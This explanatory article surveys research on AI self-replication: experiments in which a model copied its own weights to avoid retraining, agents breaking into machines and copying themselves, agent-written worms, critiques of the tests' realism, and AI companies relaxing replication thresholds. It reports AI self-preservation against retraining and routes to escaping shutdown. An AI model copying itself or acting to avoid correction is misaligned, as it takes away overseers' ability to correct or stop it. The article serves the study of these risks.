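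Other experiments have come closer to testing this. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control. It apparently did so to avoid having its behaviour changed, not because somebody had set it the task. In another study they cite, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure.

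Such behaviour has usually depended on conditions that researchers set up. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

An AI system that can plan can also write a worm that follows fixed rules. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents with conflicting tasks had written self-copying malware against each other. Such a worm needs no GPU and can spread as fast as its rules allow. Its fixed rules would be a weakness, as in other worms, but an agent that was still running could write a new version when the old one stopped working, as Conficker's operators did in 2009. This would combine the speed of a fixed worm with some of the flexibility of a planner, and tests that check only whether models copy themselves would miss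 it.

### Objections to the experiments

Most critics of these studies object that the test conditions were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the Palisade research was valuable but that its results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no defensive layers, and each stored login details where an agent could find them, which real websites rarely do.

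Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized the Anthropic study more harshly. Nolan reports that Kurtzer described the experiment as "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, told them to spread and gave them targets that needed no password. According to The Dispute Index, he saw no hacking, agency or self-replication in the experiment.

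Kurtzer is right that the agents in the eight-machine test had nothing to break into, and that a model directing events from another server has not copied itself. On its own, that test shows a capable model can find devices and install software on them without help. But Guan and colleagues' worm had to break in, and Palisade's open-weight models broke in and copied themselves in full.

His objection that researchers told the programs to spread is a good reply to anyone who thinks these results show AI systems choosing to escape. It doesn't answer worries about worms, because earlier worms such as WannaCry were harmful even though people had written them to spread.

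Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the paper, drew a much more alarming conclusion, telling *The Guardian* that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiments support his conclusion better for small open-weight models than for the most capable ones. No closed model in the Palisade trials had access to its own weights, and running a very large model would take much more hardware than most servers have.

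### Company thresholds for replication

Air and colleagues describe how some AI companies moved away from treating autonomous replication as a warning sign that required a response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, at first required a stricter set, called ASL-3, for any model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 the company reclassified replication as a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI released the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which moved replication from the abilities the company tracks to a research category, so replication no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

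Both companies therefore relaxed their rules while models were getting better at replicating. The old rules would not have stopped the Palisade or Guan worms from copying themselves, because those worms ran on open-weight models that anyone can download. The rules would have mattered more for a closed model that might steal its own weights, since ASL-3 includes stronger security against theft. This kind of theft becomes more of a concern as models improve, and only the companies are in a position to prevent it.

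### Outside the laboratory

None of these results came from a worm loose on the Internet. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman's statement in October 2026: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LameHug, a program that stole documents and used a language model on a remote service to write the commands it ran. It did not copy itself. Later that year Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude to break into organisations. Guan and colleagues note that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each operation. Claude had much more autonomy than LameHug, but people still chose the targets, and the attack did not spread by copying the model.

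Criminals may not yet have much reason to build an AI-driven worm. The Shai-Hulud worms follow fixed rules and don't have to find a GPU, yet they already collect passwords and keys from many organisations.
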